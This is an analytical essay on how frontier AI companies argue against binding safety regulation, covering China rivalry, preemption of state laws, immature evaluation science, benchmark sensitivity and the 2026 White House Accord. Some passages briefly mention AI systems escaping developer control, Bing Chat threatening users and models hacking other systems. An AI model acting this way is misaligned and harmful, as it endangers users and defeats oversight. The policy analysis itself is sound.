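In early 2025 the White House invited comments on a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) replied that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and listed American state laws among China's advantages, arguing that they are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies" than with Chinese ones. This is true, especially of Chinese models that anyone can download and run.

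OpenAI's most specific objection was to state regulation of "frontier model security". Its example was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed six months earlier. The bill would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut a model down. Instead of such laws, OpenAI proposed a partnership with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies that joined would let officials learn about their models and test them. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from state rules on frontier models.

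OpenAI also cited competition with China to argue against copyright limits on AI training. It said Chinese developers probably already have access to all the data they want, so such limits would hold back only American companies. At the same time, it asked for more regulation of others, including coordinated bans on Huawei's chips.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the other companies' submissions. Google wrote that policy decisions "will determine the outcome" of a "global AI competition", and that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It asked for federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. Anthropic also wanted to preserve American dominance, but the passages Abiri quotes from its submission concern different obstacles. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to "rapid AI deployment", and warned that a shortage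 of energy might force developers overseas. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, which would mean more oversight.

Notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took to his 2018 Senate testimony included the same argument, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Competition with China has thus been used as an argument against antitrust action, copyright limits and state safety laws. The argument could be right in any of these cases, but a company has to show what effect the particular control would have, and citing China's progress doesn't show that.

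### Preemption of state AI laws

The companies also argue for preemption on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws is bad for safety as well as for business. A safety team that must describe one incident in ten formats has less time to investigate it. States might even make contradictory demands, such as one requiring a company to keep records that another requires it to delete. A single national standard would avoid these problems, and federal officials can see classified intelligence that state officials can't.

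OpenAI supported the complaint about a patchwork of state laws with a count of 781 AI bills, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) repeated. But the figure counts proposals on every kind of AI, and most bills never pass. Few of those that do concern the safety of frontier models. One is California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A company that meets the strictest state's rule can usually do the same everywhere. To show that the patchwork harms safety, the companies would have to name the duties that conflict, or the safety work they dropped to comply.

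A preemption bill's effect on safety depends on what it would put in place of the state laws. The proposed replacements have changed a lot since 2025.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | What it offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Rules on frontier model security, for companies that take part | A voluntary partnership with the federal government |
| House bill, May 2025 | AI regulation in general, for ten years | No federal AI safety rules |
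| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits of frontier companies twice a year |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Few; states could go further in most areas | Mandatory risk assessment, testing and outside evaluators |

The House passed the ten-year moratorium, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't override those laws by itself, and OpenAI had acknowledged in its submission that preemption would require an act of Congress.

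The draft of June 2026, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release and that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate negotiators then offered considerably more. Their draft combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to stop dangerous models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block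 unsafe models*.

Congress had not settled the question of preemption by the end of November 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a hotly debated issue". He had publicly opposed the 2025 moratorium. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" on safety regulation, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees, but would accept preemption on ordinary matters such as deepfakes and content labels.

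A person who cares only about safety could reasonably accept the Senate's exchange, because a working federal power to block a model would be stronger than SB 53. But if a bill suspended state laws at once, while the federal duties waited for an agency to write rules and hire staff, companies would have less oversight for a year or more in return for a promise of more later.

### When the argument holds

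A simple game shows how rivalry can make a rule backfire. A careful side and a rival each decide whether to slow down for safety or race. The numbers below rank each side's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the careful side's number first.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful side slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Careful side races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side prefers to race whatever the other does, so both race and get their second-worst outcome. A rule that binds only the careful side makes it slow down while its rival races, which is its worst outcome. If the two sides rank the outcomes this way, the companies are right to object to such a rule. A rule that binds both sides makes both slow down, which they each prefer to both racing, so the rivalry is also a reason to adopt a rule of this kind.

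The rankings themselves may be wrong. If each side fears losing control of its own AI more than it wants to win, then slowing down together is better than racing alone, and the 3s and 4s change places. Neither side then has a reason to race if it expects the other to slow down, so they mainly need a way to check that the other is doing so. Many of the companies' own staff want one. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would let everyone slow down together.

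The table shows what each side wants. Whether the world becomes safer depends on how much safer the careful side really is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster is 10% if the careful side leads and 20% if the rival does, and that the rival has a 20% chance of leading. The overall risk is then 12%. A rule that halves the risk from the careful side to 5% makes the world safer unless it raises the rival's chance of leading above about 47%. A poor rule that only cuts the careful side's risk from 10% to 9% does harm if it raises the rival's chance of leading above about 27%.

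The calculation changes if the careful side is careful only when a rule requires it. If fear of the rival makes it cut corners until its AI is as dangerous as the rival's, the risk without a rule is 20% whoever leads. As long as the halving rule still brought the careful side's risk down to 5%, it would be worthwhile unless it made the rival certain to win. So a company that uses the rivalry argument has to show that it would be much safer than its rival while racing it.

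All of this assumes that only the leader's AI matters. If a rival reaches the same capability six months later with weak safeguards, the danger still arrives. The lead then makes people safer only if the leader uses those six months to reduce the danger, for example by strengthening other people's computer systems against attack, rather than just to stay ahead.

### Abiri's case against the "Regulation Sacrifice"

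Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up safety rules to move faster than rivals, on the theory that a country can win first and deal with the risks afterwards. He argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies enough to matter, and winning the race brings more security than hasty development destroys, and he rejects all three assumptions.

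On the first, he cites figures from Stanford's AI Index. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. OpenAI helps explain why in its own submission, which says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Many others can soon afford a capability that only the richest companies can afford today.

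Scores like these probably exaggerate how close the two countries are. Once most good models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores on it can't differ much, even if the models differ a lot on harder work. In November 2026 Amodei put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

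A lead may also count for more than it used to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. If progress is four times as fast, a six-month lead covers what used to be two years of advances. This is the best reply to Abiri's first point, because his figures come from a slower period. But it doesn't clearly favour deregulation, because when progress is faster, a company that skips its checks for six months also skips them over a much larger jump in capability.

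Abiri's evidence that rules do not slow innovation is less convincing. He says that firms in the British financial regulator's "sandbox" came to market 40% faster than usual, and that those that completed it received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But a sandbox lets selected firms test products under supervision and often under relaxed rules, so its success could just as well be evidence for lighter regulation. The selected firms may also have been more promising to begin with. He also notes that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress changed the system. This is good evidence that a regulator works faster with more money and fixed deadlines, but it doesn't show that review takes less time than no review.

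His argument about China is stronger. Since 2023 its government has required security assessments before companies release generative AI to the public, so Chinese developers are not racing without rules. Baidu's chatbot Ernie waited about six months for its assessment. That wait shows that China accepts delays too, but also that a rule can cause a delay large enough to matter, since six months is the lower end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead. Many of the checks China requires are for political content, and these do little to protect the rest of the world from dangerous AI.

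Abiri admits that badly designed rules slow firms. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, which he says raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most. He concludes that how a government regulates matters more than whether it does. That seems right, but companies can still argue that a particular law is badly designed.

Abiri's third argument, about security, is strong where a lead can be stolen. He mentions a 2023 breach in which an intruder obtained details of OpenAI's internal work. If a rival can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, then racing ahead gives the rival a better model too. A law requiring companies to guard their weights would slow them a little and protect the lead they say they care about. But Abiri goes too far when he says that deregulation guarantees AI that nobody can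 control, because companies have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe, and some may succeed.

He also describes how the argument reinforces itself. American politicians cite China, while Chinese officials accuse the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony". In 2023 China dropped a plan for blanket licensing of generative AI, and the legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its firms a short-term advantage. Each government can then cite the other's leniency to justify its own. In the game above, a side that drops its rules to win expects to move from 3 to 4, but if the other side does the same, both end up at 2.

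### Companies' promises and their competitors

Frontier companies have applied the same reasoning to their own voluntary commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for its most dangerous models. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

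Anthropic has loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy over time, citing what rivals might do. The first version, from September 2023, allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, a footnote extended the exception to cases where any frontier developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and added that if it ever used the exception, it would press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, a third version dropped the central promise to stop training whenever safeguards fell short, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers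 with the weakest protections would set the pace.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had drawn a very different conclusion from rivalry, promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first and to start helping it.

The idea behind the exceptions is sound for some risks but wrong for others. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to build a weapon, a second model with the same knowledge adds little danger. But if two companies each run an AI with an independent 5% chance of escaping the company's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.75%. The second company nearly doubles the danger, and the first company's recklessness doesn't excuse it for doing so.

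Each exception could also justify the next. One company might relax its safeguards to just above the weakest competitor's, a third might treat that as the new normal, and so on. OpenAI's requirement to stay above the other developer slows this decline but doesn't stop it. A law that set a minimum for every developer would remove the companies' stated reason for the exceptions, at least where the competitors are American. The clauses are therefore better evidence for binding rules than against them.

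### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for its rivals to slow down. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his reason, "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The time was mainly for protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Anthropic also said that it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety work, in addition to dozens it had already moved (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

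Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he now drew a different conclusion from the rivalry argument than the 2025 submissions had. He wanted American law to require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators with roughly the access of employees, and to let the government block dangerous models. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic would itself wait 14 days as an experiment.

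These rules could suit Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for the industry to slow down. A slowdown that binds everyone tends to preserve the leader's position. Amodei had written in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf concluded that governments should set the pace instead of chief executives. Amodei's proposals would give the government much of that power.

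The delay alone was harder to explain by profit, because it gave competitors a six-week advantage, whereas a law would have delayed them too. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. They may have expected the delay to cost little, or they may have valued the reputation for safety it brought, so the rise is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives.

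In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If it is right, Anthropic gave the world almost no extra time to prepare, but it also gave up almost none of its lead. It could still benefit from better security, which does not depend on slowing anyone down. A regulator could require the same security improvement from every company before its next training run, and companies would have very little reason to refuse on the grounds that rivals would not slow down.

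Waiting periods would have a larger effect. Lifland's group predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It estimates a delay of about four months from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates agree, but this is weak confirmation because both depend on the same model of how AI progress will speed up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer inadequate almost beyond words.

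These figures give a rough idea of how long a country can slow down alone for safety. If Amodei is right that America leads by 6 to 12 months, a 60-day wait that bound only American companies would use up between a sixth and a third of the lead, leaving America still ahead. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September to gain for safety research would use up the whole lead, so it requires either China's cooperation or some way to slow China down. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. His group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would have the country resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

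## Is the science of AI safety too young for binding rules?

Frontier companies have also resisted binding rules by arguing that nobody yet knows how to measure whether an AI model is safe. If a legislature acts too early, they say, it may write bad tests into law, and safety teams will then spend their time passing those tests instead of looking for real dangers. Researchers can partly check this argument now, unlike a forecast about China, by studying how well the tests work and which rules depend on them.

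### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

In response to a 2023 request for comment, OpenAI wrote that "the science of AI risk evaluations is nascent" (Yew and Judge, 2025, *Anti-Regulatory AI*). Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it will help someone make a weapon. OpenAI wanted the government to focus on improving them. It did not yet treat their immaturity as a reason to avoid binding rules, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's bill on safety plans and audits, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. In March 2025, it asked the federal government for a voluntary partnership. The science had advanced since 2023, so its immaturity can't explain why OpenAI came to want less regulation.

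Anthropic's Dario Amodei took a different position in an August 2024 letter on SB 1047, writing that the "nascency" of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The month before, Anthropic had proposed changes to the bill. It wanted the law to make companies publish safety plans and to hold them liable for catastrophes they caused, with courts considering how good the plan had been. It did not want the state to punish companies for poor precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic's approach would give companies a reason to improve their precautions as the science advanced, while officials might go on enforcing whatever seemed right in 2024.

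The legislature adopted some of these changes. Amodei then wrote to the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic had used the immaturity of the science to argue for a particular kind of law. The weak point of its proposal is that liability comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a million people.

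SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report safety incidents. It also protects employees who warn of danger. Under the law, no official decides whether a model is safe enough, and legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, though it would have preferred a federal law. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August had asked the governor to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with the federal government. After the governor signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmony with federal rules. In December both companies spoke in favour of the RAISE Act, a similar law in New York. Both already published safety frameworks, so these laws required little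 change from them.

### Safety techniques as a way around the law

Yew and Judge argue that companies can also use safety technology to weaken regulation. They take the idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing networks such as KaZaA. A mechanism of avoidance places conduct outside an existing law or makes a breach harder to detect. A mechanism of change steers future law in the company's favor. Wu attributed change mainly to lobbyists and litigators. Yew and Judge add that engineers contribute when their techniques make voluntary standards look sufficient.

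Encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. Companies present it as protection for privacy and security, but they can also argue that it puts data outside privacy laws, which usually apply only to data that identify a person. In 2018 Google and Mastercard made a deal to find out whether people who had seen an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. They used private set intersection, which lets two parties match their records without showing each other the underlying lists. Google said that neither it nor its partners could view the other's identifiable data. This protects customers against leaks and prying employees, but it doesn't help those who don't want Google to study their shopping at all, and consent rules exist partly for them.

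Google made a related argument in 2021, in its comments on the EU's draft AI Act. With federated learning, a model learns from data that stay on users' devices, and the company receives only the resulting adjustments to the model. Google wrote that such techniques would make it difficult to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" or to give officials direct access to the data. A company can't hand over data it does not hold, but officials could still test how well the finished model works for different groups of people. The privacy benefit is therefore a reason to change how officials check these models. The final Act contains no explicit exemption for such techniques.

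Frontier companies' voluntary safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, tie safeguards to the results of evaluations. The companies present these evaluations as rigorous, and OpenAI calls its own "science-backed", but they stress how immature the evaluations are when they write to governments. Yew and Judge describe this as a loop. Claims of rigour make the voluntary policies look trustworthy, while claims of immaturity make it seem wise to fund more research before legislating. That research then makes the policies look more rigorous still, and regulation stays voluntary.

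A safety test can be good enough for a company's internal policy but too poor for a statute, because a company can replace a misleading test within a week, while a legislature may need years. However, the company can also replace a test because it dislikes the result. Government testing does not fully solve this problem. The UK's AI Security Institute tests companies' models but often keeps its results secret for security and commercial reasons, so the public can't tell whether a company acted on them.

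Meta and some other companies release open models, whose weights anyone can download. They say this promotes innovation and shared research, and often that it improves safety. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models should be safer because many outsiders can examine them. Companies also sought legal exemptions for open models. Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, and the final Act does exempt open-source systems unless they are high-risk, fall under its bans or have transparency duties. The AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. Since nobody has settled how open a model must be to count as "open source", a company can claim the label, and perhaps the exemption, without publishing its training data.

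The claim that openness makes AI safer is partly true, because researchers can test a downloaded model and examine its inner workings without the developer's permission. They usually can't do this with a model that runs on a company's servers. But anyone can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies after discovering a danger. Requiring Meta to shut down copies on other people's computers would make no sense. Meta can still write a safety plan and test a model before releasing it, so the case for openness doesn't support an exemption from those duties.

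Yew and Judge do not argue that these techniques necessarily fail to protect people. Encrypted messaging protects Meta's users from eavesdroppers, including Meta, and also spares Meta the cost of answering some police requests. Yew and Judge show that a technique can have a legal use that companies leave out of their advertising, but they offer much less evidence that companies adopted it for that reason. A regulator can welcome the technique and still refuse the exemption without deciding what the company's motive was.

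### When a demand for evidence delays the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that regulators should rely on evidence, but argue that too high a standard of proof can stop the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep it to themselves. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report on the choices that had led to it, so other developers could not learn from them. Companies may also avoid creating evidence. The paper quotes a legal guide's warning that an engineer's email about a possible defect can later help the other side win a lawsuit.

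If the law doesn't require companies to record dangers and report incidents, there will be little evidence of harm, and opponents can cite that lack of evidence against such a law. Something like this happened with SB 1047, which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed partly on the grounds that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The bill's safety plans and audits would have produced some of the missing evidence, whether it showed a serious risk or not.

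Casper and colleagues compare these objections with earlier campaigns over tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". These cases show that an industry with something to hide can use the argument, but not that everyone who uses it is hiding something. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. A fair test would include false alarms too, where waiting for evidence was wise.

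Casper and colleagues mainly criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published in 2024. It calls for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy", and sets out four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks. Casper and colleagues object that nobody could tell when the milestones had been reached. They also point out that five of the 17 authors had industry ties that the article didn't disclose, including a vice president at Meta and a co-founder of the data company Databricks. A later note disclosed that several authors had other affiliations but did not name them. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the argument, though most of the authors were not among those five.

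Defenders of evidence-based policy can reply that the standard of proof should rise with the harm a mistake would do. If a legislature bans a useful product by mistake, people lose its benefits for years, and the companies that might have shown the mistake may no longer exist. In their article, they ask for the high standard only in such cases. They also call for incident reporting and monitoring, although they give regulators no particular role in either. In a 2025 article in Science, Bommasani and a larger group wrote that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it. The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussing their paper with them.

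Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, takes a harder line and opposes any new regulatory regime until people understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The criticism applies most strongly to his position, because only AI companies have the information needed to estimate the added danger. Casado's firm invests in AI companies, so it gains from the delay.

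### Which rules need mature science?

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that process rules should not wait, because they supply the missing knowledge. They propose 15 measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully enacted nine of these and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. California has since added several through SB 53.

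*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that some rules need better science. The researchers took 160 dangerous requests from AIRBench, a set of safety tests based on government rules and company policies, and wrote each one in 20 ways. The versions differed in details such as capital letters and punctuation, or in the wording of the instructions around the request. The researchers tested 11 models on every version and used another model to judge the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points depending on the format, and for one it varied by as much as 20. If a law set a pass mark of 90%, a model that scored between 78% and 98% could pass or fail depending on the format, and a developer who knew the scores could choose a format that passed.

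The models were small or fairly old, and today's frontier models may be steadier. But the paper also makes a deeper objection by comparing AI with cars. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at 60, because they understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model refuses a request, so a good score on one set of questions guarantees little about its score on the next.

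Rules differ a lot in how much they depend on such tests.

| Rule | What officials need to know | What goes wrong if tests are poor |
|---|---|---|
| No release above a fixed level of risk | How dangerous a new model is | Dangerous models pass and safe ones fail |
| Minimum score on a named benchmark | Whether the score predicts behaviour in use | Developers train models to pass the benchmark |
| Outside audit with published findings | Who is competent and independent | Auditors disagree, or miss a danger |
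| Registration above a threshold of computing power | How much computing power the developer used | Very little, though some harmless models need registering |
| Incident reporting | What happened | Very little, though some reports prove trivial |
| Duty to follow a published safety plan | What the company promised and did | The company keeps a weak promise |

The argument that the science is too immature is therefore strong against the rules at the top of the table and weak against those at the bottom, with audits in between. Auditors have to use the same unreliable tests as the companies, but they do not have to reach a verdict from the results. They can also publish their methods so that others can find the flaws in them.

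Process rules also have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the harm from a little unnecessary registration "practically negligible", which is fair for a form but less so for continuous monitoring of a product with millions of users. Reports also do no good if an agency has nobody to read them. Companies also fear that the reports will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues concede that this might happen, but say it would be because the information had persuaded people. It is inconsistent for a company to ask legislators to wait for evidence and then object to reporting because it might provide that evidence.

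Stanovsky and colleagues would rather regulate uses than rely on benchmarks. For high-risk uses, they want a human in the loop and audits of what the system does in practice. For other uses, they want warnings to users. They count self-driving cars as high-risk, but Waymo's record makes a compulsory human driver hard to defend. The record does support audits, because IIHS could judge the cars from crash reports without understanding the software.

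### When a weak standard makes AI less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) prove in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that an easy safety standard can leave AI less safe than having no rule if it applies only to the firms that put a model to a particular use. Legislators who doubt the science may be tempted to limit a rule in either of these ways. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI and chooses how safe to make it. A downstream firm, such as a maker of medical chatbots, then adapts it and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. If the law sets a standard for the downstream firm alone, the developer can cut its own safety work, knowing that the firm must make up the difference to meet the standard.

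Let *x* be the safety the developer provides, *y* the safety of the final product, and *d* the developer's share of the revenue. In the simplest case, revenue equals *y*, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The developer's profit is *dy* − *x*², and the downstream firm's is (1 − *d*)*y* − (*y* − *x*)². If the two firms split the revenue equally, different rules have the following results.

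| Rule | Safety from the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream standard of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Downstream standard of 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Standards of 0.5 for the developer and 1 downstream | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With the standard of 0.49, the developer stops investing in safety and earns more, while the downstream firm does all the safety work and makes almost no profit. A standard of 0.38 is worse for the public, because safety falls by almost a quarter. A standard below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest in safety as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives both firms a share, there is a weak standard that backfires. A standard at or above the level of safety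 that firms would reach without a rule cannot backfire in this way.

The proof depends on assumptions that may not hold. It treats safety as one number that everybody can measure, but the companies say nobody can measure safety that way yet. It also assumes that firms comply fully, that their costs rise with the square of the safety they add, and that customers pay more for a safer product. If customers cared only about performance, firms would have little reason to invest in safety without a rule, so a weak standard would have little investment to reduce. The result concerns standards for how safe a product must be, and doesn't apply directly to a duty to report incidents.

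Even so, it bears on the dispute over SB 1047, because many of the bill's opponents wanted legislators to regulate uses of AI instead of AI models. In the economic model, developers gain from a weak rule on uses. The last row of the table, where both firms face a standard, is better for everyone. Both firms earn more because each can rely on the other to do its part. A company that asks for regulation might therefore be protecting both its profits and the public.

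### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a set of voluntary commitments called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, submit to outside assessment, and have an independent board committee review progress.

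The September text gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
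| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

A company can meet the deadline for auditors by signing a contract, because the auditors have no deadline to finish. The Accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but thought it left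 questions open.

Four of the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had made similar promises before. They were among the seven companies in the *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which the Biden administration announced in July 2023. Those commitments included testing by outside experts before release. More than three years later, the same companies are promising to hire an auditor. The new promise may be better, because an auditor who examines a company's controls can find problems that a test of one model would miss. A lot depends on who chooses the auditors and whether they can publish what they find. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and an agency that gave poor ratings risked losing the business. Yew and Judge see the same danger in safety evaluations that AI companies help to fund.

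The Accord also weakens the argument that the science is too young for binding rules. Six leading companies have agreed to write minimum standards by the end of January and to let outsiders examine their work. If they can do that, the science is mature enough for a law that requires every frontier company to write standards, follow them and admit an auditor. The science may still be too young for the government to write one standard for all of them. Zuckerberg told reporters the agreement was "a start", and the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

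Until Congress acts, California may be able to enforce part of the Accord. Under SB 53, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its published safety framework. If a company put its new standards and its promise of an audit into that framework, breaking them could violate the law. If it left them out, they would remain voluntary. Several of the companies have asked for federal preemption, which could remove this means of enforcement before anyone had used it.

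## Do companies' evidence and lobbying match their moral claims?

Some companies ask legislators to wait for better evidence, but Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that businesses cite far fewer sources than universities or campaign groups do when US agencies invite comments on AI policy. OpenAI privately asked European officials for lighter rules, then publicly called for regulation. In 2025 and 2026, AI executives and investors put tens of millions of dollars into American elections, often through advertisements that didn't mention AI.

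### Citations in public comments

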